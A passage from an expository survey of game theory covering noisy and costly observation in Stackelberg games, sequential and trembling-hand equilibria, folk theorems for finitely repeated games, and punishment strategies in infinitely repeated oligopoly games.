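| 90 percent, five rounds | 20 | 7 | 14 |
| 90 percent, ten rounds | 11 | 3 | 9 |

Bagwell's pure equilibrium predicts play best in the first round with the least reliable signal, where most leaders chose C. With experience, leaders moved toward S, and when the signal was 99 percent accurate, almost all of them were choosing it by the end. Oddly, leaders used their advantage less consistently when followers saw their moves perfectly. Huck and Müller suspect that these students understood the game after two rounds and became bored, since few of those who chose C had been punished for choosing S.

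In the pure equilibrium, followers play C even after signal s. In the experiment they did so in fewer than 8 percent of cases, no more often than when they saw the leader play S directly. Followers treated the signal as if it were the action, and leaders learned to rely on this.

Huck and Müller conclude that experienced players may have reached the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium. Leaders' behavior in the last rounds fits it well, but the evidence on followers is weaker. In this equilibrium, followers who see signal c play S 49 percent of the time if the signal is 99 percent accurate, and 37.5 percent of the time if it is 90 percent accurate. Over all rounds of the experiment, they did so only about one time in seven. Followers rarely saw signal c in the late rounds, so the experiment could not properly test this part of the equilibrium.

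A simpler explanation is that it made sense to trust the signal. Even in the last round, 5 percent of leaders chose C in the group with 1 percent noise, and at least 18 percent did in the groups with 10 percent noise. Signal c was therefore more likely to be correct than not.

*Noisy leadership* (Müller, Spiegel and Güth, 2002) reports another duopoly experiment, in which followers saw either the leader's exact output or nothing. Leaders gained more when followers were more likely to see their choice, as the theory predicts, but they did not fully exploit their position. Followers who saw the leader's output produced slightly more than their best response, while those who saw nothing tried to predict it and responded optimally. Müller and colleagues interpret the overproduction as punishment of leaders who tried to take more than an equal share.

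### When looking has a price

*The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs* (Vardy, 2004) considers a follower who can see the leader's move perfectly but has to pay to look. In a pure-strategy equilibrium, the follower already knows what the leader will do, so they never pay, even if looking costs almost nothing. The leader then cannot influence the follower, so both play as in the simultaneous game.

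Randomizing can again restore the leader's advantage. Suppose looking lowers the follower's payoff by 0.01 in Bagwell's example, and the leader plays S with probability 0.99. A follower who plays S without looking loses 1 whenever the leader has played C, an expected loss of 0.01, and so is indifferent about looking. If the follower looks half the time and otherwise plays S, the leader gets 5 from S and an average of 5 from C (4 if the follower looks, 6 if not), and so is indifferent between the two moves. This is an equilibrium, and it gives the leader the same payoff as perfect observation.

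In many standard models, however, the leader cannot randomize in equilibrium. Morgan and Várdy (2005), in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, studied contests in which two players spend effort to win a prize. Suppose the prize is worth 15 to the leader and 10 to the follower, and each player's chance of winning equals their share of total effort. If they choose simultaneously, the leader spends 3.6 and expects a net gain of 5.4. If the follower sees the leader's effort for free, the leader spends 5.625, the follower spends 1.875 instead of 2.4, and the leader's expected gain rises to 5.625. Any cost of looking, however small, returns both players to the simultaneous outcome.

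The proof has three steps:

1. Whatever the probability that the follower looks, the leader's expected payoff is a strictly concave function of effort, which means that its slope falls steadily as effort rises. The leader therefore has one best effort level and does not randomize.
2. The follower can work out this effort level, so looking brings no benefit and the follower never pays for it.
3. Since the follower's effort does not respond to the leader's, each chooses a best response to the other's expected effort, as in the simultaneous contest.

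The same argument applies to the duopoly with a price of 12 − Q. The leader earns 18 if the follower sees its output for free, but only 16 if seeing it costs anything. Morgan and Várdy extended the result to a range of oligopoly models in *The Fragility of Commitment*.

Their 2005 paper also contains an important exception, a tournament in which the follower can pay to see the result of the leader's effort, as when the second long jumper sees how far the first one jumped. The result depends partly on luck, so even a follower who knows exactly how hard the leader tried learns something from it and will look if the price is low enough. The leader then keeps the full advantage. In lobbying, by contrast, a rival may find out how much a group has spent, but nobody knows how effective the spending was until the vote.

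In *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, Pelosse lets the follower buy a signal of the leader's move, at a cost that rises with the signal's precision. If the leader is more likely to win, the model has an equilibrium in which the leader randomizes and earns more than if observation were free and perfect. But the model also assumes that a leader who randomizes uses a device to do so, and that false signals come from the same probability distribution as the leader's choices. The result may therefore depend on these assumptions as well as on how precision is priced.

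### How certain followers would have to be

All these negative results require a follower who is sure of the leader's move without seeing it. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, consider this unrealistic because a follower may doubt the leader's preferences, beliefs or rationality. Such a follower has a reason to observe the leader's move, which gives the leader a reason to influence what the follower sees.

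In one example, each firm gets 6 if both choose the Cournot output. If the leader commits to a larger output and the follower responds by producing less, the leader gets 7 and the follower 2. The follower sees the leader's choice with probability p, and the leader does not know whether the follower has seen it. If p is at least 3/4, there is a pure equilibrium in which the leader gets 7. If p is at most 2/3, the leader gets only 6. In both cases the follower does equally well whether or not it sees the leader's choice, because it can predict that choice.

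When p is between these values, the leader randomizes, and the follower benefits from seeing the leader's choice. At p = 0.7, the leader chooses the larger output two-thirds of the time and has an expected payoff of 6.4. The follower's expected payoff is about 3.33 if it sees the choice and about 2.67 if it doesn't.

We can apply their argument to Bagwell's example by supposing that the leader sometimes plays the wrong action by accident. If this happens 2 percent of the time and the signal is wrong 1 percent of the time, the follower expects S with a probability between 0.02 and 0.98, whatever the leader intends. The follower then does best to trust the signal, so the leader intends S and the Cournot equilibrium disappears. If accidents happen only 0.5 percent of the time, the Cournot equilibrium survives. In this game, doubt about the leader removes the Cournot equilibrium only if it is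 greater than the noise in the signal.

Morgan and Várdy cite a 1999 result by Maggi that the leader's advantage can also return if the leader has private information. They also show that it returns if players do not always choose the best action but choose better actions more often than worse ones.

### Why subgame perfection cannot settle the matter

Under perfect observation, the plan "play C whatever the leader does" is an empty threat, because a follower who sees S gets 2 from playing S and only 1 from playing C. In the noisy game, the same plan is part of the pure equilibrium, and subgame perfection does not rule it out.

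After signal s, the follower doesn't know whether the leader played S or C, so neither position begins a subgame. The only subgame is the whole game, so every Nash equilibrium is subgame perfect.

The noise also makes the plan credible. A follower who expects C and sees signal s attributes it to an error, so playing C is optimal. Stricter equilibrium concepts don't rule out the plan, because both signals can occur whatever the leader does. The follower can therefore always calculate how likely each of the leader's actions is, and a Nash equilibrium already requires the best response to those probabilities.

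In other games without proper subgames (subgames smaller than the whole game), some positions are never reached in equilibrium, and a player's plan there may be unreasonable. Selten gave an example in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*. Player 1 gives the move to player 2 or to player 3. If player 2 gets it, player 2 can end the game, with a payoff of 1 for everyone, or pass the move to player 3. Player 3 doesn't know who passed the move, and chooses L or R:

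| Who gave player 3 the move | Player 3 plays L | Player 3 plays R |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Player 1** | 0, 0, 0 | 3, 2, 2 |
| **Player 2** | 0, 0, 1 | 4, 4, 0 |

In one Nash equilibrium, player 1 gives the move to player 3, who plays R, and player 2 plans to end the game if given the chance. The payoffs are (3, 2, 2). Player 1 would get only 1 by giving the move to player 2, so player 2 never has to act. But if player 2 did get the move, passing it to player 3, who would play R, would give player 2 a payoff of 4, while ending the game would give 1. Subgame perfection does not rule out this equilibrium because player 2's decision does not begin a subgame. Player 3 may move next, without knowing whether player 1 or player 2 passed the move.

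### Adding beliefs to strategies

In 1982, David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced sequential equilibrium, which deals with this problem by specifying what players believe as well as what they do. A belief assigns a probability to each of the positions in an information set, which the player to move cannot tell apart. As Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 2*, sets out the definition, strategies and beliefs together form a sequential equilibrium if they meet two conditions:

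- **Sequential rationality.** At every information set, including those never reached, the player's strategy is a best response to the other players' strategies, given the player's beliefs.
- **Consistency.** We can obtain the beliefs by imagining that every player takes every action with at least a tiny probability, calculating by Bayes' rule how likely each position would then be, and letting the imagined strategies approach the actual ones.

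Player 2's plan to end the game fails the first condition, so the equilibrium with payoffs (3, 2, 2) is not sequential. In some sequential equilibria, player 1 gives the move to player 2, player 2 ends the game, and everyone gets 1. In one of these, player 3 plans to play L. Whether that plan is reasonable depends on whose mistake player 3 would blame for unexpectedly getting to move. If b is the probability that it was player 1's, player 3 expects 1 − b from L and 2b from R, so L is best if b is at most 1/3. Such a belief is consistent if, for example, player 2 slips three times as often as player 1, which makes b about 1/4.

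Consistency doesn't determine which slips are more likely, so one game can have many sequential equilibria that differ only in beliefs about events that never happen. It does require all players to share the same view of these slips. Without consistency, beliefs at unreached information sets could be almost arbitrary, and some of the resulting equilibria would not be subgame perfect. Every sequential equilibrium is subgame perfect, and every finite game has at least one sequential equilibrium.

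Selten's own solution, trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, relies on small mistakes and doesn't mention beliefs. Each player's strategy must be a best response when the others make mistakes with some small probabilities, and must remain one as those probabilities shrink to zero. If players 1 and 2 are forced to make mistakes equally often, player 3 would think each equally likely to be responsible and would prefer R. But player 2 would then pass the move on deliberately. In equilibrium, player 3 plays R with probability 1/4, which makes player 2 indifferent, and player 2 passes the move on about twice as often as player 1 gives it to player 3, so b is again 1/3.

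If mistakes at different information sets are independent, every trembling-hand perfect equilibrium is also a sequential equilibrium when paired with suitable beliefs. For almost all payoffs, the two concepts lead to the same outcomes. Under perfect information, every information set contains a single position, so only one belief is possible at each, and sequential equilibrium is the same as subgame-perfect equilibrium.

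Both concepts treat an unexpected move as an accident and assume that everyone will play rationally afterwards. Experiments give little support to the resulting prediction in Selten's game. In *Taming Selten's horse with impulse response*, Neugebauer, Sadrieh and Selten (2025) had 378 people play it for 50 to 230 periods and choose in each period how often to take each action. The predicted outcome, in which everyone gets 1, occurred in 10 to 17 percent of plays. The outcome (3, 2, 2), which is better for all three players, occurred in about 40 percent of plays when partners changed and in 73 percent when the same three people stayed together.

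However, these players were not following the equilibrium that Selten rejected. Player 2's most common strategy was to pass the move on every time, which Selten had argued was sensible if player 2 expected player 3 to play R. Play settled on a mixture of strategies that was not an equilibrium of any kind but gave players 1 and 2 higher payoffs than the trembling-hand equilibrium predicts.

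## Whether past play can matter in a game repeated a fixed number of times

Extra capacity, forfeits and prepaid lawyers affect later play by changing what a player can do or wants to do. In a repeated game, the players instead face the same choices and payoffs in every period, whatever has happened before. Game theorists call the game played in each period the stage game. Past moves can influence the players only through what they expect of each other, as with the favor before the matching game. If everyone knows how many periods there will be, this influence depends on how many equilibria the stage game has.

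### A single stage equilibrium

Ray (2006), in *Repeated Games*, uses a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player earns 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the stage game. Suppose the players repeat this game ten times and each player's total payoff is the sum of their payoffs from the ten rounds.

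We work backward from period 10. Nothing the players do in that period can change what they earned in the first nine. Subgame perfection therefore requires an equilibrium of the stage game after every history, so both players defect, even after nine periods of cooperation. In period 9, each player expects to get 1 in period 10 whatever happens in period 9. Adding 1 to every payoff in the table changes nobody's best response, so both defect again. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Each player ends up with 10, although cooperating throughout would have given each 20.

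The proof uses only one fact about the prisoner's dilemma, that later payoffs don't depend on what the players do now. Osborne (2018), in *ECO2030*, states the general result that if every equilibrium of the stage game gives the same payoffs, then in any subgame-perfect equilibrium the players play a stage equilibrium after every history. If the stage game has just one equilibrium, they repeat it regardless of the past. This holds for any fixed number of repetitions and every discount factor. For instance, in the duopoly with a price of 12 − Q, both firms produce 4 units in every period.

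Nash equilibrium alone would allow more. Osborne gives a game whose only equilibrium is (B, B). It is the same for both players, so the table shows only the payoff of the player who chooses the row:

| | Other player plays A | Other player plays B | Other player plays C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Play A** | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| **Play B** | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| **Play C** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the players repeat the game four times. They plan to play A twice and then B twice, and to switch permanently to C if anyone departs from A in the first two periods. Following the plan gives each player 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 10. A player who deviates in period 1 gets at most 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 7, and one who deviates in period 2 gets at most 9. The plan is therefore a Nash equilibrium, but it relies on an empty threat, because if both players were about to play C in period 4, either could gain 1 by playing something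 else. The only subgame-perfect equilibrium is to play B four times, for a total of 8.

In the prisoner's dilemma, even empty threats can't produce cooperation. A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff the other players can impose when that player responds as well as possible. In Ray's prisoner's dilemma it is 1, the same as each player gets from mutual defection, so players can't threaten each other with anything worse than the equilibrium payoff. Sorin (1992), in *Repeated Games with Complete Information*, proves that if a stage game's equilibria give all players their minmax payoffs, so does every Nash equilibrium of the finitely repeated game.

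### Two stage equilibria

Ray then changes the prisoner's dilemma by adding a third action:

| | C | D | E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **C** | 5, 5 | 0, 0 | 0, 6 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 4, 4 | 0, 1 |
| **E** | 6, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single period nobody would play C, because E always gives more. But the game has two equilibria in pure strategies, (D, D), which pays 4 each, and (E, E), which pays 1 each. Suppose the players meet twice and plan as follows:

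- In the first period, both play C.
- In the second period, both play D if both played C before, and otherwise both play E.

In the second period, the plan has the players in a stage equilibrium after every history, so neither can gain by switching alone. This is true even after a deviation, when playing E as punishment lowers each player's payoff by 3. In the first period, following the plan gives 5 + 4δ, where δ is the discount factor. The best deviation is to play E, which gives 6 now and 1 later, worth 6 + δ. The plan is therefore subgame perfect if 5 + 4δ ≥ 6 + δ, which means that δ must be at least 1/3.

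With more periods, players can play C in every period except the last, when they play D, so their average payoff approaches 5 as the number of periods grows. More periods also make some cooperation possible for players who are slightly too impatient for the two-period plan. In a three-period game, a deviation in the first period can lower the deviator's payoff by 3 in each of the other two. Cooperation in the first period then requires 3δ + 3δ² ≥ 1, or a δ of at least about 0.264.

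If the two stage equilibria have similar payoffs, the players need more periods at the end of the game in which a deviation can be punished. In an example of Osborne's, a player can gain 1 by deviating, and the stage equilibria give payoffs of 1 and 1/2. The players cooperate until three periods remain, then play the better equilibrium if no one has deviated and the worse one otherwise. A player who deviates in the last cooperative period gets 4 + 3 × 1/2 = 5.5 from then on, compared with 3 + 3 × 1 = 6 for following the plan.

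It can be enough for one player to have more than one equilibrium payoff. Yang and Rinard (2023), in *Emergence of Locally Suboptimal Behavior in Finitely Repeated Games*, give an example in which player 2 gets 1 whatever happens. Player 1 gets these payoffs:

| | Player 2 plays left | Player 2 plays right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Player 1 plays up** | 3 | 0 |
| **Player 1 plays down** | 2 | 1 |

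In a two-period game without discounting, player 1 may play down against left in the first period, although up would raise player 1's payoff in that period by 1. If player 1 plays up, player 2 will play right in the second period, and player 1 will get 1 instead of 3.

Player 2 gives up no current payoff here, because a player with only one equilibrium payoff has nothing to gain or lose later and so always plays a best response in the current period. Yang and Rinard prove that this is the only extra restriction in two-player games. If just one player has several equilibrium payoffs, the players can depart from stage equilibria in a long enough game exactly when some combination of strategies is a best response for the player with one payoff but not for the player with several. If both players have several, any combination that isn't an equilibrium is enough.

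A game may have to be very long before past play can matter. In a family of games that Yang and Rinard construct, player 1 must randomize between two actions, one of which can give a much lower payoff than the best action. Later periods have to make up the difference, and each can contribute at most 1. If the difference is 100, the players can only play stage equilibria in games of fewer than 50 periods, but they can also play in other ways in games of more than 101. An analyst who solved the game for 2, 3 and 4 periods and found no effect of history could easily conclude, wrongly, that history has no effect at any length.

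### What a long finite game allows

Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved a folk theorem showing that many games have a wide range of equilibrium payoffs when repeated enough times. Suppose each player has at least two different payoffs among the equilibria of the stage game and, if there are three or more players, that their payoffs can vary independently of one another. Take any average payoffs that the players could reach by some mixture of outcomes and that give each player more than the minmax payoff. If the game is long enough, some subgame-perfect equilibrium yields average payoffs as close to these as we like.

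In Ray's game with C, D and E, for example, the players need not share the benefits equally. Suppose they play 101 periods without discounting. They alternate between (C, C) and (E, C) for 100 periods and finish with (D, D), and they play E for the rest of the game if anyone deviates. Player 1 averages about 5.5 and player 2 about 2.5. In every second period player 2 gets 0 and could get 1 by playing E, but would then lose at least 3 in later periods.

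That plan is simple because (E, E) already holds both players to their minmax payoff of 1. In other games the worst equilibrium is much better than the minmax payoff, so the players need harsher punishments, and they need a reason to carry them out. Benoît and Krishna (1998), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, build such plans from the end of the game:

1. Reserve a fixed number of periods at the end for stage equilibria. Normally the players cycle through every player's best and worst equilibrium. If a player has deviated shortly before, they play that player's worst equilibrium until the end. Nobody can gain by departing from either sequence.
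2. Repeat the cycle often enough that losing it outweighs anything a player could gain in the periods just before it, when there is too little time left for other punishments.
3. In all earlier periods, punish a deviator by holding him or her to the minmax payoff for a while. Then move to a path that is worse for the deviator than the paths that follow other players' punishments. Anyone who refuses to help punish becomes the next to suffer, so helping is worthwhile.

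The first two steps take the same number of periods however long the game is. If they take 60 periods, they make up 6 percent of a 1,000-period game and 0.6 percent of a 10,000-period game. Their effect on average payoffs therefore shrinks toward zero as the game gets longer, although without them cooperation would unravel backward from the last period.

Benoit and Krishna also found a three-player game that shows why payoffs have to vary independently. Players 2 and 3 always get the same payoff, and each has a minmax payoff of 0. Holding player 2 to 0 requires player 3's help, but player 3 would also get 0 and can raise both payoffs to 1 by not helping. The same is true with the roles reversed. Yang and Rinard show that, even if players can randomize, one of the two can always secure at least 0.5 in each period, so their average payoff is at least 0.5 in every equilibrium, however long the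 game.

### Smith's necessary and sufficient condition

A player with only one equilibrium payoff can sometimes be given a second one by using the different equilibrium payoffs of another player. Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, illustrates this with three players who don't discount the future. Player 3 chooses L or R and always does better with L.

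- When player 3 plays L, players 1 and 2 get 2 each in every equilibrium. Player 3 gets 3 in one equilibrium and 2 in others.
- When player 3 plays R, players 1 and 2 are left with a game of their own. Its only equilibrium gives them 2 and 1, while player 3 gets −1.
- When player 3 plays R and player 2 plays an action called r, player 1 gets at most 0, and players 2 and 3 get −1 if player 1 responds optimally.

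In a single period, only player 3 has more than one equilibrium payoff. But if enough periods follow, the threat of getting 2 instead of 3 in each of them will induce player 3 to play R. Player 3 gives up 4 now by playing R, so the threat works only if at least four more periods follow. With five repetitions, player 2 therefore has a second equilibrium payoff, which is 1 lower than the usual total of 10.

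The players can now use this difference to influence player 2, who gives up 2 by playing r. If player 2 refuses, player 3 plays R in the next two periods, and player 2 loses 1 in each. Player 3 will do this only if enough periods remain afterwards to threaten player 3 in turn. Player 1 then gets 0 in the first period, where previously the only possible equilibrium payoff was 2. Smith states that player 1 has a second equilibrium payoff once the game is repeated at least 19 times, but with these payoffs ten repetitions appear to be enough: one for r, two for punishing player 2 and seven for threatening player 3.

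Smith calls a game's Nash payoffs recursively distinct if a chain like this eventually reaches every player. He proves that the finite-horizon folk theorem holds if they are recursively distinct and fails if they are not. To see why it fails, consider the players whom no chain reaches:

1. In a one-period game, each of them has a single equilibrium payoff.
2. Suppose the same is true in every game of up to T periods. In the first period of a game with T + 1 periods, their later payoffs are then fixed, so each plays a best response in the current period.
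3. Given what the other players do, these players must therefore be in an equilibrium of the game that remains among them. Since no chain reaches them, every such equilibrium gives them their usual payoffs, so nothing changes in the longer game.

Either all players can be influenced and the folk theorem holds, or some players get the same payoff in every equilibrium, however many times the game is repeated. Smith's condition rarely admits a game that Benoit and Krishna's excludes, because if a game has several equilibria, almost any small change in its payoffs gives every player different payoffs across those equilibria. Smith describes his contribution as mainly conceptual.

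Smith's proof also needed repair. He had extended the theorem to games in which some players have equivalent payoffs, meaning that they rank all outcomes, and lotteries over them, the same way. For these games he replaced the minmax payoff with the most that any of the equivalent players can secure. Demeze-Jouatsa (2018), in *A note on “Necessary and sufficient conditions for the perfect finite horizon folk theorem”*, found that players can then gain by deviating from the strategies in Smith's proof.

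In the counterexample, players 1 and 2 always get the same payoff, and the plan is meant to give every player 1.5 per period. The punishment is supposed to hold player 1 to a payoff of 1, but player 1 can get 2 by responding optimally, and the strategies prescribe no response to this further deviation. Player 1 can therefore trigger the punishment repeatedly, lose payoff in only one period out of five, and average at least 1.6 in a long game. Demeze-Jouatsa confirms Smith's theorem with a different proof. The original approach still works when no two players have equivalent payoffs.

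These theorems give conditions under which all payoffs above the minmax are possible. *A complete folk theorem for finitely repeated games* (Demeze-Jouatsa, 2020) characterizes the payoffs that pure-strategy subgame-perfect equilibria can approach as the horizon grows in any finitely repeated game, including games that don't meet these conditions.

### Why an endless horizon is not what matters

Many introductions contrast the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation unravels, with the infinitely repeated one, where patient players can sustain it. In general, an infinite horizon is neither necessary for cooperation, as Ray's example with C, D and E shows, nor sufficient, as Benoît and Krishna show.

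One example in the literature is a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 2 if they cooperate and 0 if both defect. A player who defects alone gets x, and the other gets −3. The game never ends, but the discount factor declines each period, with δₜ = 1/2 + γᵗ/2 and γ between 0 and 1. If γ = 0.99, the discount factor starts at 0.995, falls to about 0.68 by period 100 and is almost 1/2 by period 500. Choosing γ close enough to 1 keeps the players patient for as long as we like.

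If x is 5, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome, however close γ is to 1. If x is 4, patient players can reach any feasible payoffs that give each player at least the minmax payoff of 0.

The difference arises late in the game, when the discount factor is close to 1/2. Permanent cooperation from the next period on is then worth about 2 × (1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 2 to each player. If x is 5, defecting gains 3 immediately, so losing future cooperation can't deter it. Promising one player a larger share of the future doesn't help, because the other has the same temptation. Once cooperation is impossible from some period on, it unravels backward from there, as in a game with a last period. If x is 4, defecting gains only 2. The discount factor always stays above 1/2, so future cooperation is worth more than 2, and the threat of ending it deters defection in every period.

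Benoît and Krishna conclude that the important question is whether the players face a final phase, finite or infinite, in which they can threaten each other severely enough. They use this idea to criticize Ariel Rubinstein's argument that games with a known final date should be modeled as infinite because people generally perceive them as endless. They find it odd that otherwise rational players would treat 20 rounds as infinitely many. The infinite model also gives little reason to expect cooperation to break down near the end, although it typically does in experiments.

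We can add a suitable final phase to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose x is 5, and before play begins each player puts money into a joint account that will be worth 8 at the end. Both players then announce how to divide it, and they get the money only if their announcements match. Equal shares of 4 are an equilibrium of this last stage, but so is giving everything to either player. Each player can therefore lose 4 for defecting late in the game, which is more than the 3 that defecting gains in a single period. In a long game with patient players, the account makes cooperation possible throughout, even though it is tiny compared with total payoffs.

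In 1995, Douglas Bernheim and Aniruddha Dasgupta studied a borderline case, games in which the chance of another period declines toward zero. If the stage game has finitely many actions and only one equilibrium, past play has no influence. Any outcome other than that equilibrium gives some player at least a fixed gain from deviating, and eventually the entire future is worth less than that gain.

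If players can vary their actions continuously, as firms do when they choose quantities, they can cooperate a little less each period, so the temptation to deviate shrinks as future play becomes less likely. Under some technical conditions, cooperation survives if the chance of continuing falls slowly enough. A chance that halves every period, from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/8, meets this requirement.

### Players who settle for almost the best

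Unraveling also requires players to take every gain, however small. Roy Radner (1980) required only that no player could raise his or her average payoff by more than a small amount ε. Suppose two players repeat Ray's prisoner's dilemma 100 times and plan to cooperate throughout, switching to defection if anyone defects. The best deviation is to defect in the last period, which gains 1 in total, or 0.01 per period. The plan is therefore an approximate equilibrium if ε is at least 0.01, and a longer game would allow a smaller ε.

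A small average loss can still add up to a large total, however. In a game with 10,000 periods, an ε of 0.01 would let a player give up 100 in total. Chou and Geanakoplos therefore proposed in 1988 limiting the total a player can give up. But near the end of the game, even a small total can be a large part of the payoff that remains. For example, a player who cooperates in the last period of the prisoner's dilemma gets 2 but could have had 3 by defecting. Benoît and Krishna prove a folk theorem for equilibria in which the total loss has a fixed limit and the average loss is as small as we like.

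When actions are continuous, any positive tolerance is enough, as Chou and Geanakoplos showed. The duopoly with a price of 12 − Q illustrates how a negligible tolerance grows into full cooperation. Each firm earns 16 in the Cournot equilibrium with 4 units each, and 18 if both produce 3. Suppose the firms don't discount the future, are willing to forgo a total of 0.0225, and return to 4 units each for the rest of the game if either deviates. They can then follow this plan:

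| Period | Output per firm | Profit per firm | Gain from deviating now | Later loss from deviating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fourth from last and earlier | 3 | 18 | 2.25 | at least 3.65 |
| Third from last | 3.13 | 17.96 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Second from last | 3.59 | 17.31 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Last | 3.9 | 16.38 | 0.0225 | 0 |

In the last period, if both firms cut output from 4 to 3.9 units, each earns 0.38 more and could gain only a further 0.0225 by deviating. The threat of losing that 0.38 supports a larger cut one period earlier, which supports a still larger cut in the period before that. If the firms optimized exactly, they would produce 4 units in every period.

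A small reward at the end can replace the tolerance. If each firm received 0.0225 for sticking to the plan, producing 3.9 units in the last period would be fully optimal. Benoît and Krishna suggest that the gold watch some companies give retiring employees, or slight guilt about betraying a long-standing partner, may work this way.

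## Building rewards and punishments when the game has no fixed end

In a game with no known last period, players can always promise rewards or threaten punishments, even if the stage game has only one equilibrium. The discount factor δ may reflect impatience, the chance that the game continues for another period, or both. We state payoffs as averages by multiplying a player's discounted total by 1 − δ, so a firm that earns 18 in every period has an average payoff of 18.

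To construct an equilibrium in which past moves matter, an analyst chooses a path for the players to follow and a punishment for each player who leaves it. By the one-shot deviation principle, these strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium if no player can gain by deviating once from the path or from any punishment.

### Permanent punishment in the duopoly

In the duopoly with a price of 12 − Q, each firm earns 16 in the stage equilibrium, where each produces 4 units, and 18 if they share the monopoly profit by producing 3 each. If one firm produces 3, the other can earn at most 20.25, by producing 4.5.

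In a trigger strategy, a deviation sets off a permanent change in behavior. Suppose both firms produce 3 units until someone deviates, and 4 units forever after. Once they are producing 4, neither can gain by deviating, because they are repeating a stage equilibrium whatever happens. We therefore only need to check the original path:

18 ≥ (1 − δ) × 20.25 + δ × 16

This holds if δ is at least 2.25/4.25, or about 0.53. James Friedman showed in 1971 that the same method supports any feasible payoffs that are better for every player than some stage equilibrium, if the players are patient enough.

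Less patient firms can still collude partially. If δ is 0.2, the trigger strategy lets each firm produce about 3.64 units and earn a profit of 17.2. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application*, a chapter on cartels, shows that collusion is harder with more firms, because each firm's share of the monopoly profit shrinks while the gain from expanding output remains large. Sharing the monopoly profit equally requires a δ of about 0.75 with ten firms and 0.96 with a hundred.

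### A short, harsh punishment

Firms can collude at a much lower δ if they punish each other more severely but for a shorter time. Suppose that after any deviation both firms produce 5 units for one period and then return to 3. If either firm deviates during the punishment, they repeat it. Producing 5 each brings a profit of 10, and the best deviation is to produce 3.5, which earns 12.25. The two checks are:

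| What the firms should produce now | Profit from complying | Profit from deviating | Gain now | Loss next period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 units each | 18 | 20.25 | 2.25 | 8 |
| 5 units each | 10 | 12.25 | 2.25 | 8 |

In both cases, a firm that deviates earns 10 instead of 18 in the next period. Neither firm deviates if 8δ is at least 2.25, so a δ of about 0.28 is enough.

Economists call this a stick-and-carrot strategy. The stick hurts both firms, including the one that did nothing wrong. That firm would like to cut its output during the punishment, but doing so would delay the return to high profits.

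A milder punishment of 4.5 units each requires a δ of 0.5, because it deters the original deviation less. A harsher one of 5.5 units requires a δ of about 0.41, because the firms are more tempted to abandon the punishment. Five units is the best one-period punishment that keeps the price above zero.

Abreu's *Extremal Equilibria of Oligopolistic Supergames* (1986) found that the best symmetric punishments in a class of oligopoly models have this stick-and-carrot form. According to a passage quoted in *A note on Abreu (1986)* (2010), the carrot is the most profitable collusion the firms can credibly offer each other. The analyst therefore solves for the best punishment and the best collusion together. With a δ of 0.2 and a positive price, the firms produce about 3.29 units normally and 4.71 as punishment. They earn 17.8 each in normal periods, compared with 17.2 under the trigger strategy.

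### Making punishers willing to punish

A firm could threaten to produce 12 units forever if its rival deviates. This threat would deter deviations in a Nash equilibrium because it would hold the rival to its minmax payoff of 0. But the threat is not credible, because the punisher would also earn nothing and would rather stop.

Threatening to punish anyone who fails to punish doesn't always solve the problem. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, illustrate this with the following game:

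| | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **C** | 1, 1 | 0, −2 |
| **D** | −2, 0 | −1, −1 |

C is always the better action in a single period, and each player's minmax payoff is 0. Suppose a public random signal assigns both players C 55 percent of the time and D 45 percent of the time, which gives each an average payoff of 0.1. They could do better by always playing C, but we want to know whether expectations about later play can support even this poor outcome.

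A player told to play D gains 1 by playing C. Suppose the other player responds by playing D for a while, which holds the deviator to 0. The deviator loses only 0.1 on average in each period of punishment, so without discounting the punishment must last more than 10 periods. The punisher gets −2 per period and would stop punishing unless threatened with about 240 periods of punishment. Whoever had to carry out that threat would need to face about 5,000 periods of punishment for refusing, and so on.

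Robert Aumann, Lloyd Shapley and Ariel Rubinstein proved in the 1970s that escalating punishments of this kind work if players don't discount the future. With discounting, even an endless punishment reduces a player's total payoff by only a limited amount, so at some stage the next threat is too weak.

In Fudenberg and Maskin's solution, both players carry out the punishment together. After any deviation, both play D for one period and then return to the original plan. If either plays C during the punishment, they repeat it. A player who deviates, whether on the original path or during the punishment, gains 1 now and loses an average of 1.1 in the next period. A δ of at least 0.91 is therefore enough to deter deviations without further threats.

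The same approach works in every two-player game. Each player holds the other to the minmax payoff for a set number of periods, and any deviation restarts the count. The punishment must be long enough to outweigh the gain from deviating, but short enough that going through it and returning to the original path gives each player more than the minmax payoff. If the players are patient enough, some punishment length meets both requirements.

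### One punishment for each player

A strategy in a repeated game can prescribe a different response to each of infinitely many histories. Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, proved that analysts can ignore most of this complexity when they study pure-strategy equilibria. With n players, n + 1 paths are enough: the path that the players intend to follow and one punishment path for each player. Abreu calls such a plan a simple strategy profile. The argument has three steps:

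1. Take any subgame-perfect equilibrium. Whenever player i deviates, replace what follows with the equilibrium that is worst for i. This punishment is at least as severe as the original one, so i still has no reason to deviate.
2. The punishment path is itself the path of an equilibrium, so some threat keeps each player on it. Replace those threats in the same way. A player who deviates from his or her own punishment simply starts it again, and if another player deviates, that player's punishment begins.
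3. Every deviation by player i now leads to the same path, whatever i did and whenever it happened.

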